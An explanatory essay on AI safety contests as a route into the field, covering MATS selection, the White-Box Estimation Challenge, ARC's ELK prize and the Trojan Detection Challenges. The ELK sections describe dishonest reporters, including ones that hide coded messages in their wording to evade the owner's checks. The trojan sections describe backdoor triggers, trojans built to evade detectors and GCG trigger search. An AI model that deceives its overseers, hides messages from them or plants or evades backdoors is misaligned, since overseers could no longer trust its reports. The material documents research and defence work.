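# AI safety competitions and prizes as an entry route for engineers

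## How a contest can lead to work in AI safety

AI safety is research and engineering that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their makers never intended. Organisations in the field have run open contests for some years. They publish a technical problem, anyone may send in an answer, and the best answers earn money, a conference talk or a place on a public ranking. The ML Safety Newsletter devoted an issue to such prizes in 2022. Entrants that year could detect hidden behaviour in neural networks ($50,000), find tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones ($250,000) or build models that forecast world events ($625,000).

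Contests appeal to engineers with no research papers or contacts in the field because organisers can judge an answer without knowing who sent it. However, a good result does not necessarily lead to paid work.

### What the engineer lacks

Engineers who struggle to get into AI safety often already have the engineering skill they need. *AI safety technical research*, a career review from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on high-impact careers, repeats two rules of thumb from employers. DeepMind's safety team would probably interview a research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Both rules date from 2022 or earlier, before AI agents could do much of that work.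 A good engineer may well have met them without such help, but an employer who had never heard of the engineer had no way to know that.

The selection formula of MATS, a twelve-week fellowship that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, puts numbers on the gap. For its summer 2026 cohort MATS gave each applicant to its empirical track a composite score:

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

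Software engineering makes up 30% of technical execution, or about a tenth of the total. MATS also multiplies the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is far from the mentors' topics. An excellent programmer from a payments company, for example, can get full marks for software engineering and still score well below a mediocre programmer with two relevant papers.

MATS also asked its alumni in 2025 what the fellowship had done for them. Thirty-two named greater skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. (The accompanying summary ranks skill below connections and credentials, which these counts don't support.) The survey was voluntary and leans towards people who did well. Still, much of what they valued was what economists and recruiters call a signal, meaning evidence of ability that an employer can assess without knowing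 the person. A contest might provide a signal, but it is much less likely to provide a mentor who has watched the engineer work for three months.

### Judged and leaderboard contests

An employer can learn different things from a contest result depending on how the organisers reached it. In a judged contest, experts read the entries and decide which deserve a prize. The 2022 prize for Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) worked this way. ELK is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. In a leaderboard contest, a program scores every entry against hidden answers and ranks the teams, as in the 2022 and 2023 Trojan Detection Challenges at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

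A judged entry is a sample of the entrant's reasoning and writing. It shows how they approached an unclear problem and which objections they foresaw, which is fairly close to a researcher's daily work. But the verdict depends on the judges' taste, and outsiders learn little from a prize unless the entry is public.

A leaderboard rank is easier for a stranger to trust, since every team faced the same task and was scored by a program without regard to university. But it reveals less about judgement, because the organisers chose the question and the measure of success, and a high rank may reflect patient tuning or a teammate's work. Some organisers therefore ask for more than a score. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules*, for a 2026 contest in removing planted behaviour from language models, require the top three teams to submit their code and a detailed report.

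### From the problem to a job

The White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026 is a good worked example because its detailed terms are public. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd organise it. ARC is a research non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, and it has no link to the ARC Prize for puzzle-solving AI.

An entrant's program receives the random weights of a small, untrained neural network. In the opening configuration, the network has 8 layers of 256 neurons. The program must estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer over random inputs. One way is to run the network on many inputs and take the mean. Each run takes about a million arithmetic operations, and AIcrowd set a budget of roughly 34 billion, enough for some 32,000 runs. ARC wants methods that work directly from the weights and give a more accurate estimate with the same amount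 of computation. It hopes to eventually extend them to trained networks, where dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in testing.

The score on each network, where lower is better, is

mean squared error × max(0.5, compute used ÷ budget)

With plain sampling, halving the number of runs doubles the expected error. The fewer runs and larger error cancel out in the score between half the budget and all of it, so the sampler's score does not change. An entrant can move up the rankings only with a better algorithm.

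Understanding a contest problem takes time, and organisers don't know how many people read one and give up. AIcrowd's starter kit helps by letting newcomers begin with a few lines of Python on a home computer. Conceptual problems take longer. Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, suggested spending about 50 hours reading on a topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it, with an ELK proposal as the example.

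Entering a contest can take months of unpaid evening work. The White-Box contest ran for sixteen weeks, from a warm-up round on 28 May to a final deadline on 19 September. OscarD (2026) points out in *AI safety prizes* that would-be innovators may be too poor or too risk-averse to fund their own work on the chance of a prize. An engineer with a salary and free weekends can take that chance more easily than one who has just quit their job.

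Under AIcrowd's rules, each team then chooses a single final entry, which the organisers run on networks that no entrant has seen. That run alone decides the score prizes, so a team that has fitted its method to the public tests can drop far down the rankings. The main phase offered three prizes for score, of $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000, and a $20,000 prize for the best algorithmic contribution. Most entrants in any such contest will win nothing, but they keep their code and whatever they wrote about it.

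Prize money pays for time, but co-authoring a paper may help someone without publications more. NeurIPS (2026) gives competition organisers a chance to publish an analysis afterwards, and they may invite leading teams to join as authors. Because this is up to the organisers, an entrant should find out beforehand whether they plan to do so.

In a leaderboard contest, a team may upload files for months without speaking to the organisers, but some contests create chances for contact. The Anti-BAD Challenge invites its finalists to present at a conference session. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced community contribution prizes of $500 to $5,000, which entrants could earn without winning the contest. Useful feedback on the contest's software could count. For an engineer, reporting a well-diagnosed bug may be the easiest way to get to know the team, which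 includes ARC's researchers.

The entrant then applies for an interview, a fellowship or a grant, usually alongside people who did not enter the contest. Only a small share get through. Apart Research runs weekend research hackathons and then supports the most promising teams. By November 2025 its 45 hackathons had drawn more than 5,000 participants and produced 485 reports. Apart had taken on 105 fellows and counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, or about six placements for every thousand participants. This ratio needs to be interpreted with care because many participants have no wish to change jobs, teams write reports together, and Apart has tracked participants at its local sites poorly and expects that it missed some job changes. Apart also chose to support only a few people so that it could spend its money on those who look strongest.

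Some entrants do go on to work in AI safety. Sami Jawhar joined the technical staff of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, "largely due to an Apart hackathon project", according to Apart. Philip Quirke, an IT professional with no AI experience, went on to lead safety research at the company Martian after a fellowship and five papers. Quirke's path, in which the contest led to training and the training led to the job, is probably the more typical one.

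### Buying a result and finding people

An organiser may offer a prize for either of two reasons. One is to buy a result. OscarD describes this as paying for work after it has made progress instead of funding it in advance, and thinks it suits cases where nobody can predict the winner and anyone can check the solution. One of OscarD's examples is the trading firm Jane Street's $50,000 contest to find the phrase that triggers hidden behaviour in a language model.

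Contests can also help find people. In a reply to OscarD, a commenter named Austin wrote that prizes are "great at surfacing talent" and recalled, with some hesitation, that an essay competition by Manifold and ChinaTalk had ended with the winner being hired as an editor. Austin also doubted that a large prize pool matters much, since book-review contests on a popular blog had turned up good writers, while some very well-paid essay prizes from a large foundation had disappointing results.

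A contest can solve a technical problem without producing a recruit, for example if a tenured professor wins with a brilliant algorithm and goes back to teaching. Another contest might leave its problem unsolved but attract six unknown engineers whose intelligent failures would delight a recruiter who read all the entries. Finding a solution and finding recruits also call for different contest designs. An organiser who wants a solution can put most of the money on first place and ignore the other entries, whereas one who wants recruits should read the mid-ranked entries and reply to the people who sent them.

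ARC said it was running the White-Box contest to find better algorithms and to test how far language models can get on such a problem. It did not list recruitment as a reason. Entrants may use AI as much as they like, but ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in opaque code optimised by a language model. At least one prize therefore still rewards entrants who understand their method.

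Some contests outside AI safety are explicitly used for hiring. Entrepreneur's *This Tech Company With a History of Wild Recruiting Practices* reports that the defence company Anduril offers the top scorer in a $500,000 contest, or one member of the top team, the chance to skip the standard recruiting cycle and meet hiring managers directly.

### Courses, fellowships and self-chosen projects

Instead of entering a contest, an engineer with a few free weekends could take a free online course in AI safety from BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic start-up, or use its guide for software engineers who want to try a small project alone. The table compares these options with MATS and the Apart hackathons, using each programme's own figures.

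| Route | Time | Support | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | A weekend; for those who advance, 4–6 weeks and then 4–6 months | Free computing; cash prizes at some events | 30 placements from over 5,000 participants |
| BlueDot Impact course | 25–40 hours | Free; separate grants | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $15,000 stipend, housing, $12,000 for computing | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security |
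| Project on BlueDot Impact's plan | 20–40 hours | Small grants for course graduates | No rate; some offers and fast-tracked applications |

The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the routes. MATS made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or roughly one in eighteen. If four-fifths of that cohort end up in safety work, they will be four or five of every hundred applicants, and many of them were strong enough to find another way in. BlueDot's 25% is based on people who finished a course, some of them in biosecurity or policy, and presumably includes graduates who were already heading for safety work.

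The closest alternative to a contest is a self-chosen project. It takes about as long as a hackathon and produces the same kind of evidence, a repository and a write-up. BlueDot's guide reports that several hiring managers had made offers or fast-tracked candidates because of excellent projects. The engineer can also pick a subject that a particular employer cares about, which no contest allows. A contest offers a deadline, a comparison with other people and someone who has to read the work. For an engineer who already knows where they want to work, a project seems the better choice.

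Career guides mention contests without much enthusiasm and treat them as practice. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) lists 67 resources and includes the line "Consider joining an alignment hackathon such as an Apart Research Sprint." The same organisation's database, *List of Challenges and Prizes Related to Top Problems*, describes contests as part-time opportunities that can build skills or "help test your fit for various types of work". 80,000 Hours' longer career review names four ways to gain more machine-learning experience (jobs, replicating papers, advanced courses, study of a subfield), none of which is a contest, but it suggests attempting an ELK proposal for theoretical work. Rogers-Smith recommended the same exercise mainly as a way for readers to find out whether they enjoy the work, and told them not to conclude too much from having little to say.

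### Contests of 2025 and 2026

Of the organisers discussed here, Apart is the most clearly interested in finding recruits, and it says it uses hackathons "to filter for talent". Its November 2025 event with BlueDot drew over 1,000 participants, offered more than $20,000 in prizes, and ran online and at 15 local sites. Partners can also commission hackathons from Apart. METR used one both to collect hundreds of test tasks for AI systems and to look for people to hire, which is a rare combination for a single contest.

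Teams in the Anti-BAD Challenge, an official competition of the 2026 IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, had to remove backdoors (also called trojans) from language models without damaging the models' ordinary performance. The rules allowed five final submissions per track and 24 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. These limits keep a well-funded laboratory from outspending an individual.

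A lie-detection contest dealt with the problem of self-financing more directly. Its sponsors, Schmidt Sciences, the research-computing project NDIF and Cadenza Labs, wanted difficult datasets of lies told by language models, on which others could test lie detectors. According to the *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition*, each selected team received $10,000 and up to $2,000 in computing at the outset, with $15,000 more if its dataset met the agreed specification. However, teams had to submit a proposal to be selected, and a record of past research presumably helps with that.

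NeurIPS accepted 16 competitions for 2026, including the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, the Steerability Challenge and the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, which are all close to safety research. NeurIPS offers participants a research community, new skills and important problems to work on. NeurIPS (2025) was more direct about careers, calling competitions "excellent for learning and resume building".

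By December 2026 the deadlines for the White-Box and lie-detection contests had passed. Hackathons are more frequent, and Apart ran five between June and November 2025. An engineer with a promising entry from a closed contest can also apply to BlueDot for a grant to continue it. BlueDot accepts applications at any time and offers up to $20,000 to run a project, or $20,000 to $200,000 to leave a job and move into the field.

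## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize and what its winners did next

In January and February 2022, ARC offered up to $50,000 for ideas on ELK, the main problem its two researchers were working on. An entry was a written proposal, so entrants needed no code, computing budget or academic post. ARC judged the proposals itself. Nearly all the winners let ARC publish their names, so readers can find out where some of them work now.

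### The diamond in the vault

ARC explains ELK with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI runs the vault's locks, traps and sensors, and its plans are often too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner can check the result only through a camera. If someone hacks the camera, the owner may see a diamond even if it is gone.

ARC describes two models, a predictor and a reporter. The predictor forecasts what the camera will show. It presumably has to represent a camera hack somewhere in its internal state to forecast that the hacked camera will keep showing a diamond. The reporter reads that state and answers the owner's questions, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

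People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, uses the predictor's state to report what happened. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person watching the camera would believe happened.

| What happened | Camera image | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
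|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft with a hacked camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can't include reliable answers for cases like the hacked camera, because the people who label the data would get them wrong. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce

errors on the labelled questions + penalty

where the penalty is any extra cost that the designers attach to the way the reporter works. Neither reporter makes errors on the labelled questions, so only the penalty can separate them. A penalty on complexity or computing time may favour the wrong one. The predictor may represent the world in terms that are foreign to people, which would make an honest translation long and slow, while a model of human beliefs could be fairly compact. Entrants had to find a penalty, or some other change to the training, that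 would favour the direct translator.

Language models already show a milder version of the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares two models' answers to the question of what happens if you break a mirror. The weaker model answered that the mirror is broken, while the more advanced one repeated the superstition that you get seven years of bad luck.

### Proposals and counterexamples

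ARC ran the contest as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker looks for a counterexample, which is any possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training would still reward a dishonest answer.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features that such a situation might have. For example, the honest translation might be far more complex than the simulation of a human, or the hack might be so thorough that no later check could reveal it. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it handled all nine, so that ARC had to invent something new to break it. ARC reserved $50,000 for an idea it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. If several people sent in similar ideas during the contest, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to handle.

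One of the losing ideas relies on the camera image being the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, but the direct translator does not. An entrant might therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

A dishonest reporter can earn that reward by answering at random when a person would be unsure. Suppose the owner asks whether a guard is standing in a corridor that the camera does not cover, and a person would put the chance at one half. The reporter can use a few digits from the predictor's state as a coin toss, so its answers vary with the state but have nothing to do with the guard. It still gives the person's answer to questions that a person could answer with confidence, so it makes no errors in training. ARC had already listed this counterexample, and the best proposals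 of this kind got an honourable mention and $1,000.

A more successful idea was to reward answers that are useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state, and the reporter scores well if the guess is good. Random answers are then much less helpful, at least if the second AI has limited computing power. In *ELK contest submission*, Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar built a similar incentive into the predictor, which had to rely on the reporter's output to make its forecasts.

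The breaker replies that the reporter could hide a code in its wording. If it can phrase "yes" in 1,024 ways, its choice of phrase can carry ten bits of information to the second AI without telling the owner anything. ARC's *ELK prize results* treated this as an obvious weakness, and proposals that had it got only an honourable mention.

Better proposals restricted the reporter to a small set of answers, such as yes and no, and checked that its answers to different questions were consistent. To break these, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide its code in the choice of a whole consistent story. The camera leaves many things unsettled, especially if someone may have hacked it, so a reporter could pick whichever version of events best conveyed information to the second AI. ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this efficiently, and the proposals won prizes because the counterexample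 needed this extra pessimistic assumption. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*, another entry of this type, acknowledges that hidden information is its biggest flaw.

Sam Marks won $20,000 for proposing to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed. In his example, a thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, and raises it faster at each attempt. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so a viewer notices nothing. The theft is almost the same as in the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches from "no diamond" to "diamond". ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, in which adding the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also jump and be penalised.

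One entrant later objected to the rules and thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of a dishonest AI. That seems reasonable for choosing a safety method to use in practice. ARC's rule suited a contest because an idea failed as soon as anyone could describe a case that broke it, so entrants could test their own ideas and discard bad ones quickly.

### Results and judging

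ARC received 197 proposals and awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of them, or about one in six. These prizes averaged about $7,800. Another 24 proposals received honourable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000. ARC had counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, so the contest did not solve ELK.

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that it had not seen. But most explored approaches that its researchers had also considered, and the ideas overlapped more than ARC had expected. ARC's list of winners groups 29 entries by idea, and 16 of them are versions of the second-AI proposal.

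Paying many times for much the same idea makes more sense as a way to find people than as a way to buy a solution, since a stranger who independently reaches an idea that ARC's researchers already had can probably do some of their work. ARC said in the rules that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it.

ARC wrote that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" in judging the entries, that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes it did not have time to correct. It also warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value, because some interesting entries failed on a counterexample that was already on the list. An employer can therefore learn very little from the fact that an entrant did not win, though an ELK prize is still somewhat informative.

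Early entrants seem to have won more per entry. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 entries from 25 people before 14 January and awards of $70,000, or about $2,300 per entry. If the final totals include that round, as they appear to, the other 167 entries earned an average of about $1,200. The keenest and best-prepared people may have entered first, but later entrants may also have faced more counterexamples.

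### ARC's search for researchers

Holden Karnofsky, then on ARC's board, wrote as the contest opened that it was mostly meant to find people ARC might hire. He added that ARC was worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. In its announcement, ARC described the aim more broadly, as helping people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. ARC invited "dumb" questions and offered to tell anyone who emailed a rough outline whether it was likely to qualify, which is feedback few job applicants get.

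ARC had few jobs to offer. It consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and its notice *ARC is hiring!* said it wanted one or two more researchers in early 2022, at $150,000 to $400,000 a year, and interns at $15,000 a month. The prizes cost ARC about as much as a year's salary for one researcher in the middle of that range. Candidates filled in a short form, had a two-hour remote interview and then spent a day on site, with a longer trial where possible. ARC was open to people with no research background, and said a good candidate might already have some ideas about ELK, "even if they don't work".

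How long a proposal took depended heavily on what the entrant already knew. A member of ARC's staff described a promising newcomer as someone with a technical degree who could produce a decent proposal in about 30 hours, split equally between reading, clearing up confusions and inventing. Someone who had already thought a lot about AI alignment should need two to eight hours, and many working researchers less than one. The staff member stressed that people who took longer might still be good researchers. ARC could not apply this test from the entry alone, because it could not tell how long a finished proposal had taken.

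If each proposal took 30 hours, ARC's total payout comes to roughly $46 an hour, spread very unevenly. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest and wrote proposals that would have earned $15,000 if board members had been eligible. He had almost no formal technical education, but he had spent a great deal of time discussing AI safety, including with Christiano, an advantage few outsiders had.

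Two engineers who commented on Karnofsky's post illustrate ARC's worry about candidates who rule themselves out. One had worked in machine learning for about seven years and had thought of two strategies within two hours. They seemed so easy that the engineer suspected a misunderstanding and did not want to waste ARC's time. Other commenters urged the engineer to submit them, and ARC confirmed that it wanted to see them. The other had been a software engineer for about 15 years but had done almost no machine learning since university. This engineer had spent eight hours on the ELK report and planned to take a day off work to continue. The engineer could follow the opening easily and much of the rest with difficulty, and considered the refresher worthwhile even without a prize.

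### The first-round winners

The first-round list includes six named winners and one who asked to remain anonymous. ARC gives a total of eight, apparently because it counted Jacob Hilton twice. Four of the six named winners have a clear enough public record to compare their positions before and after the prize.

Hilton is the only prize winner known to have joined ARC. He won $10,000 alone and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel. According to MATS's profile *Jacob Hilton*, he has a doctorate in set theory, and his earlier work at OpenAI included training models from human feedback. He published a post about truthful language models on 17 January 2022, while the contest was running. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* shows that by the next recruitment round, ARC's permanent theory team consisted of Christiano, Xu and Hilton. Today ARC lists five full-time researchers, and Hilton is the only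 one of them among the named prize winners.

The contest may well have helped ARC decide to hire Hilton, since ARC could read several of his ideas. But someone with his record at OpenAI could surely have got an interview without it, and neither ARC nor MATS mentions the prize when describing him. ARC may therefore have met its hiring target partly through the contest, but the person it hired was already an established researcher. In its next notice, ARC asked for a stronger background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, although it still accepted people who had published nothing.

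Marks, who won the largest first-round prize, was a doctoral student in pure mathematics at Harvard at the time of the contest. MATS's profile *Sam Marks* lists Marks in its summer 2022 cohort of 31 fellows, a few months after the prize. Marks's homepage, *Samuel Marks*, records a doctorate in May 2023 and a postdoctoral post studying the inner workings of language models. Marks now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, whose work includes research on honesty in AI systems.

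The order of events is consistent with the prize helping Marks get into MATS, and MATS leading to the rest, but doesn't prove it. Applicants to that cohort had until 15 May to submit written answers to mentors' questions, according to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. A mathematician who could write an ELK proposal that won $20,000 could probably have answered those questions well even without the prize. The contest may have mattered more by giving Marks practice on this sort of problem or a reason to apply, but MATS's profile and Marks's homepage do not mention it.

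Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, who won $10,000, was already in the field. As a master's student in Amsterdam, Krasheninnikov was joint first author of a 2019 conference paper on how an AI could infer what people want from the state of the world around it. Krasheninnikov also worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley, and later became a doctoral student in AI safety at Cambridge. Given that record, the prize probably made little difference to Krasheninnikov's prospects.

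Scott Viteri ($10,000) had studied computer science and electrical engineering at MIT. In an undated profile with a Stanford email address, Viteri describes research on how to "bridge the gap between the worldviews of two different intelligences", a problem very close to ELK. Viteri has stayed in machine-learning research. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) trained language models so that their answers depend more on the reasoning they write down.

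Viteri was interested in the problem before the prize. ARC had given David Dalrymple $5,000 for an idea he had published before the contest opened. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple wrote that he would have been about half as likely to think of it without an earlier comment by Viteri. He asked ARC to pass a quarter of the money on to Viteri, and believed that it had. Viteri thus received some credit, and probably $1,250, for commenting in a public discussion rather than for a full proposal.

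Maria Shakhova ($5,000) and Mandel are harder to trace. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists a Holly Mandel who earned a doctorate in differential geometry at Berkeley in 2022, but this may be a different person.

### Later winners and other entrants

The full list of winners also includes both newcomers and people who were already well established. Beth Barnes, who shared a prize with Nate Thomas, was a MATS mentor by that spring. Adam Jermyn, who shared one with Nicholas Schiefer, came from astrophysics, where he was a fellow from 2019 to 2022 before becoming an independent AI safety researcher, according to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*. He now works at Anthropic, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD*.

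Jermyn is perhaps the best example of a winner who changed fields around the time of the contest. But he already had a doctorate from Cambridge and several research awards, and an astrophysicist who enters an alignment contest may already be planning to leave astrophysics. None of the winners whose earlier careers are described here was a working software engineer with no research record, the kind of person who might have needed the prize most.

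The clearest account of the contest changing someone's career concerns an entrant who is not known to have won a prize. The entrant had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, and later wrote a review of the ELK report and its effects. In January and February 2022, ELK was one of the main topics of conversation among people in the field in Berkeley. Newcomers discussed their proposals over lunch and dinner, went on weekend retreats about ELK, and used it as a first test of whether theoretical research suited them. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite possibly more than 500. The reviewer also had some sympathy with the complaint that so much attention to one problem may have made people's ideas less independent.

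Trying the problem could be useful training even when the work seemed to lead nowhere. One person who had tried it commented on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that they had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends, but had picked up a few basics of modern machine learning along the way.

The reviewer had invited a university friend to Berkeley so they could work on ELK together. The friend came, met people in the field, moved there to train in technical AI safety and became a research resident at Anthropic. The contest was the reason for the first trip, and no one has shown that it prompted a similar step for Marks or Jermyn. The later steps depended on the people the friend met and on the training that followed. The reviewer's best guess was that ELK had sped up this process considerably, but it was unclear whether or when the friend would otherwise have had a chance to come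 to Berkeley.

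## The Trojan Detection Challenges and what their winners did next

ARC judged the ELK proposals itself, but a program scored the entries in the Trojan Detection Challenges. A trojan is behaviour that someone has hidden in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The network otherwise behaves normally, so its users may not notice the trojan until it has done damage.

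### Telling trojaned networks from clean ones

The organisers of the 2022 contest trained 8,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, everyday objects or traffic signs (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). Half of the 3,000 networks in the main track contained a trojan. The trigger was either a small patch of random pixels or a random pattern blended into the whole image. For example, a trojaned traffic-sign network might identify normal images correctly but give the same answer for any image with the patch.

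Entrants received 1,000 networks labelled "clean" or "trojaned", but no examples of the triggers. They then had to score each of 1,000 test networks for how likely it was to contain a trojan. The organisers ranked teams by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network scores above a randomly chosen clean one.

Suppose a detector gives two trojaned networks scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a trojaned network with a clean one. The detector scores the trojaned network higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.

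An outsider could start fairly quickly. The organisers supplied trained networks and a starter kit with a working detector and code for loading the data and scoring results at home. In the detection and analysis tracks, they also banned entrants from training extra trojaned networks, because a team with access to a lot of computing power could have made thousands more examples. The ban relied on honesty, but winning teams had to submit their code, which the organisers checked by hand.

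The Trojan Detection Challenge split most of its $50,000 prize pool among the top three teams in each track, according to its *Prizes* page. First place in the detection track was worth $10,000. Teams could apply for $100 in computing credits, and the best team that had received them would get an extra $500. The organisers also invited each first-place team to give a short talk at the NeurIPS workshop and co-author a paper on the results. They could not send money to Russia, but entrants there could still accept these invitations.

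### The 2022 results

In all, 193 teams joined, and 70 of them made a combined 1,210 submissions. The winners beat the organisers' baselines (existing methods run for comparison) in every track.

| Task | First place | Winning score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojaned networks | Exness | 99.98% AUROC | 73.7% |
| Predict the output that the trojan forces | HRI | 98.6% accuracy | 55.7% |
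| Locate the trigger | HRI | 28.4% overlap | 6.6% |
| Build trojans that evade detectors (lower is better) | Di Tang | 49.3% AUROC | 73.9% |
| Final round: detect evasive trojans | Di Tang and IUB, level | 100% AUROC | 60.3% |

The detection test had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. Exness put roughly 50 of those pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 66,000 for the best baseline. The runner-up, QCRI, scored 99.96%, or about 100 wrong pairs, and Exness won $5,000 more in prize money. An employer could reasonably conclude that both teams had solved the task, but not that one was better than the other.

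Exness won with a surprisingly simple method. The team calculated a few summary statistics for the parameters in each layer of a network, joined them into one list and trained simple regression models to predict the label from it. This worked well on the digit and object networks. Mazeika and colleagues took the result as good news for defenders, because it suggests that a trojan is hard to insert without detectably changing the parameters.

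The winning detectors may work less well outside the contest. Entrants learned from 1,000 labelled networks that the organisers had made in the same way as the test networks, but someone checking a downloaded model has no such examples from the attacker. Most winning teams also used different methods for different kinds of network, which makes sense in a contest but leaves open whether any one detector would work on an unfamiliar model.

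Locating the trigger was much harder. The score was the area that the predicted and true patches shared, divided by the total area they covered. If the two patches are the same size, a score of 28.4% means that a little under half of each overlaps the other. The winning predictions therefore usually overlapped part of the trigger but did not match its outline.

### A flaw in the evasion score

In the evasion track, each team acted as the attacker and trained 200 trojaned networks to a given specification. The organisers tested the networks with three detectors. A team's score was the highest AUROC any detector achieved, and the lowest score won.

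An attacker can do no better than an AUROC of 50%, the level at which a detector is guessing, but the organisers' score kept improving below that point. In the four-network example, reversing the detector's scores would lower its AUROC from 75% to 25%, but the detector would be just as informative, because a defender could reverse the scores again. A team that pushed all three detectors down to 25% would therefore have ranked above a team that held them at 50%, even though its trojans were easier to find. Counting 25% as 75% would have removed the incentive to go below 50%.

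Mazeika and colleagues had not foreseen this. They reported that the flaw affected two of the three detectors, and that the winning entries still beat the baseline after allowing for it. The third detector, MNTD, was retrained on each team's trojaned networks, and the winners reduced its performance to chance, which nobody had done before as far as the organisers knew.

The final round tested detectors on the new trojans. The organisers built a fresh set of networks using the method of NJUST, the second-placed evasion team. The organisers' own baselines did badly on it, but Di Tang and IUB separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. With examples to learn from, they took a few weeks to detect trojans that had fooled every existing detector.

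### Hidden triggers in language models

The organisers moved to language models in 2023. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a detection track with two models, of 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 unwanted outputs. Entrants saw all 100 outputs but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to work out the other 800 triggers. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes a separate red-teaming track, in which entrants tried to draw undesirable behaviour out of a model trained to avoid it.

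The detection score was

(success rate + recall) ÷ 2

The success rate measured how closely the model's response to a submitted trigger matched the planted output. Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the real ones, based on shared word sequences.

One half proved much harder than the other. Top teams could produce the planted outputs almost at will, but their recall was only about 0.16. Maloyan and colleagues got about the same recall by submitting random sentences in the style of the known triggers. Teams had found hundreds of strings that set off the trojans, but hardly any were the ones the organisers had planted.

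Suri, one of the entrants, describes his attempts in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. He first built triggers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and scored below 2 out of 100. He then tried greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which starts with an arbitrary string, estimates which single-token replacements would make the wanted output more likely, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. That raised his score to about 20.

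Suri noticed that when he searched for the trigger to one planted output, the model often produced a different one. He therefore started each search from a trigger he already knew, which raised his score to about 30. He raised it to 56 by running longer and repeated searches, each drawing on the triggers found so far. By then nearly all his triggers worked, but his recall was about 13%. He raised recall to about 16% by keeping extra candidates and submitting the ones that gave the output the highest probability.

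With that result Suri came seventh of 16 on the larger model and ninth of 26 on the smaller one. His recall was close to the figure Maloyan and colleagues give for the best teams, so places near the top probably depended on small differences in recall, even though random sentences could match those recall scores. Suri's write-up is much better evidence of his ability than his rank is, because it records which ideas failed, what he noticed while they were failing and how he used it.

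### The winners

Seven teams took all 15 of the top-three places in 2022, and most of them seem to have been researchers already. PurdueRutgers, which came second in two tracks, combined two trojan detectors that researchers at Purdue and Rutgers had developed. People with addresses at the University of Washington, Indiana University and Nanjing University of Science and Technology co-wrote the summary paper. Such teams could use the contest to test their work in public, but they did not need it to get into the field.

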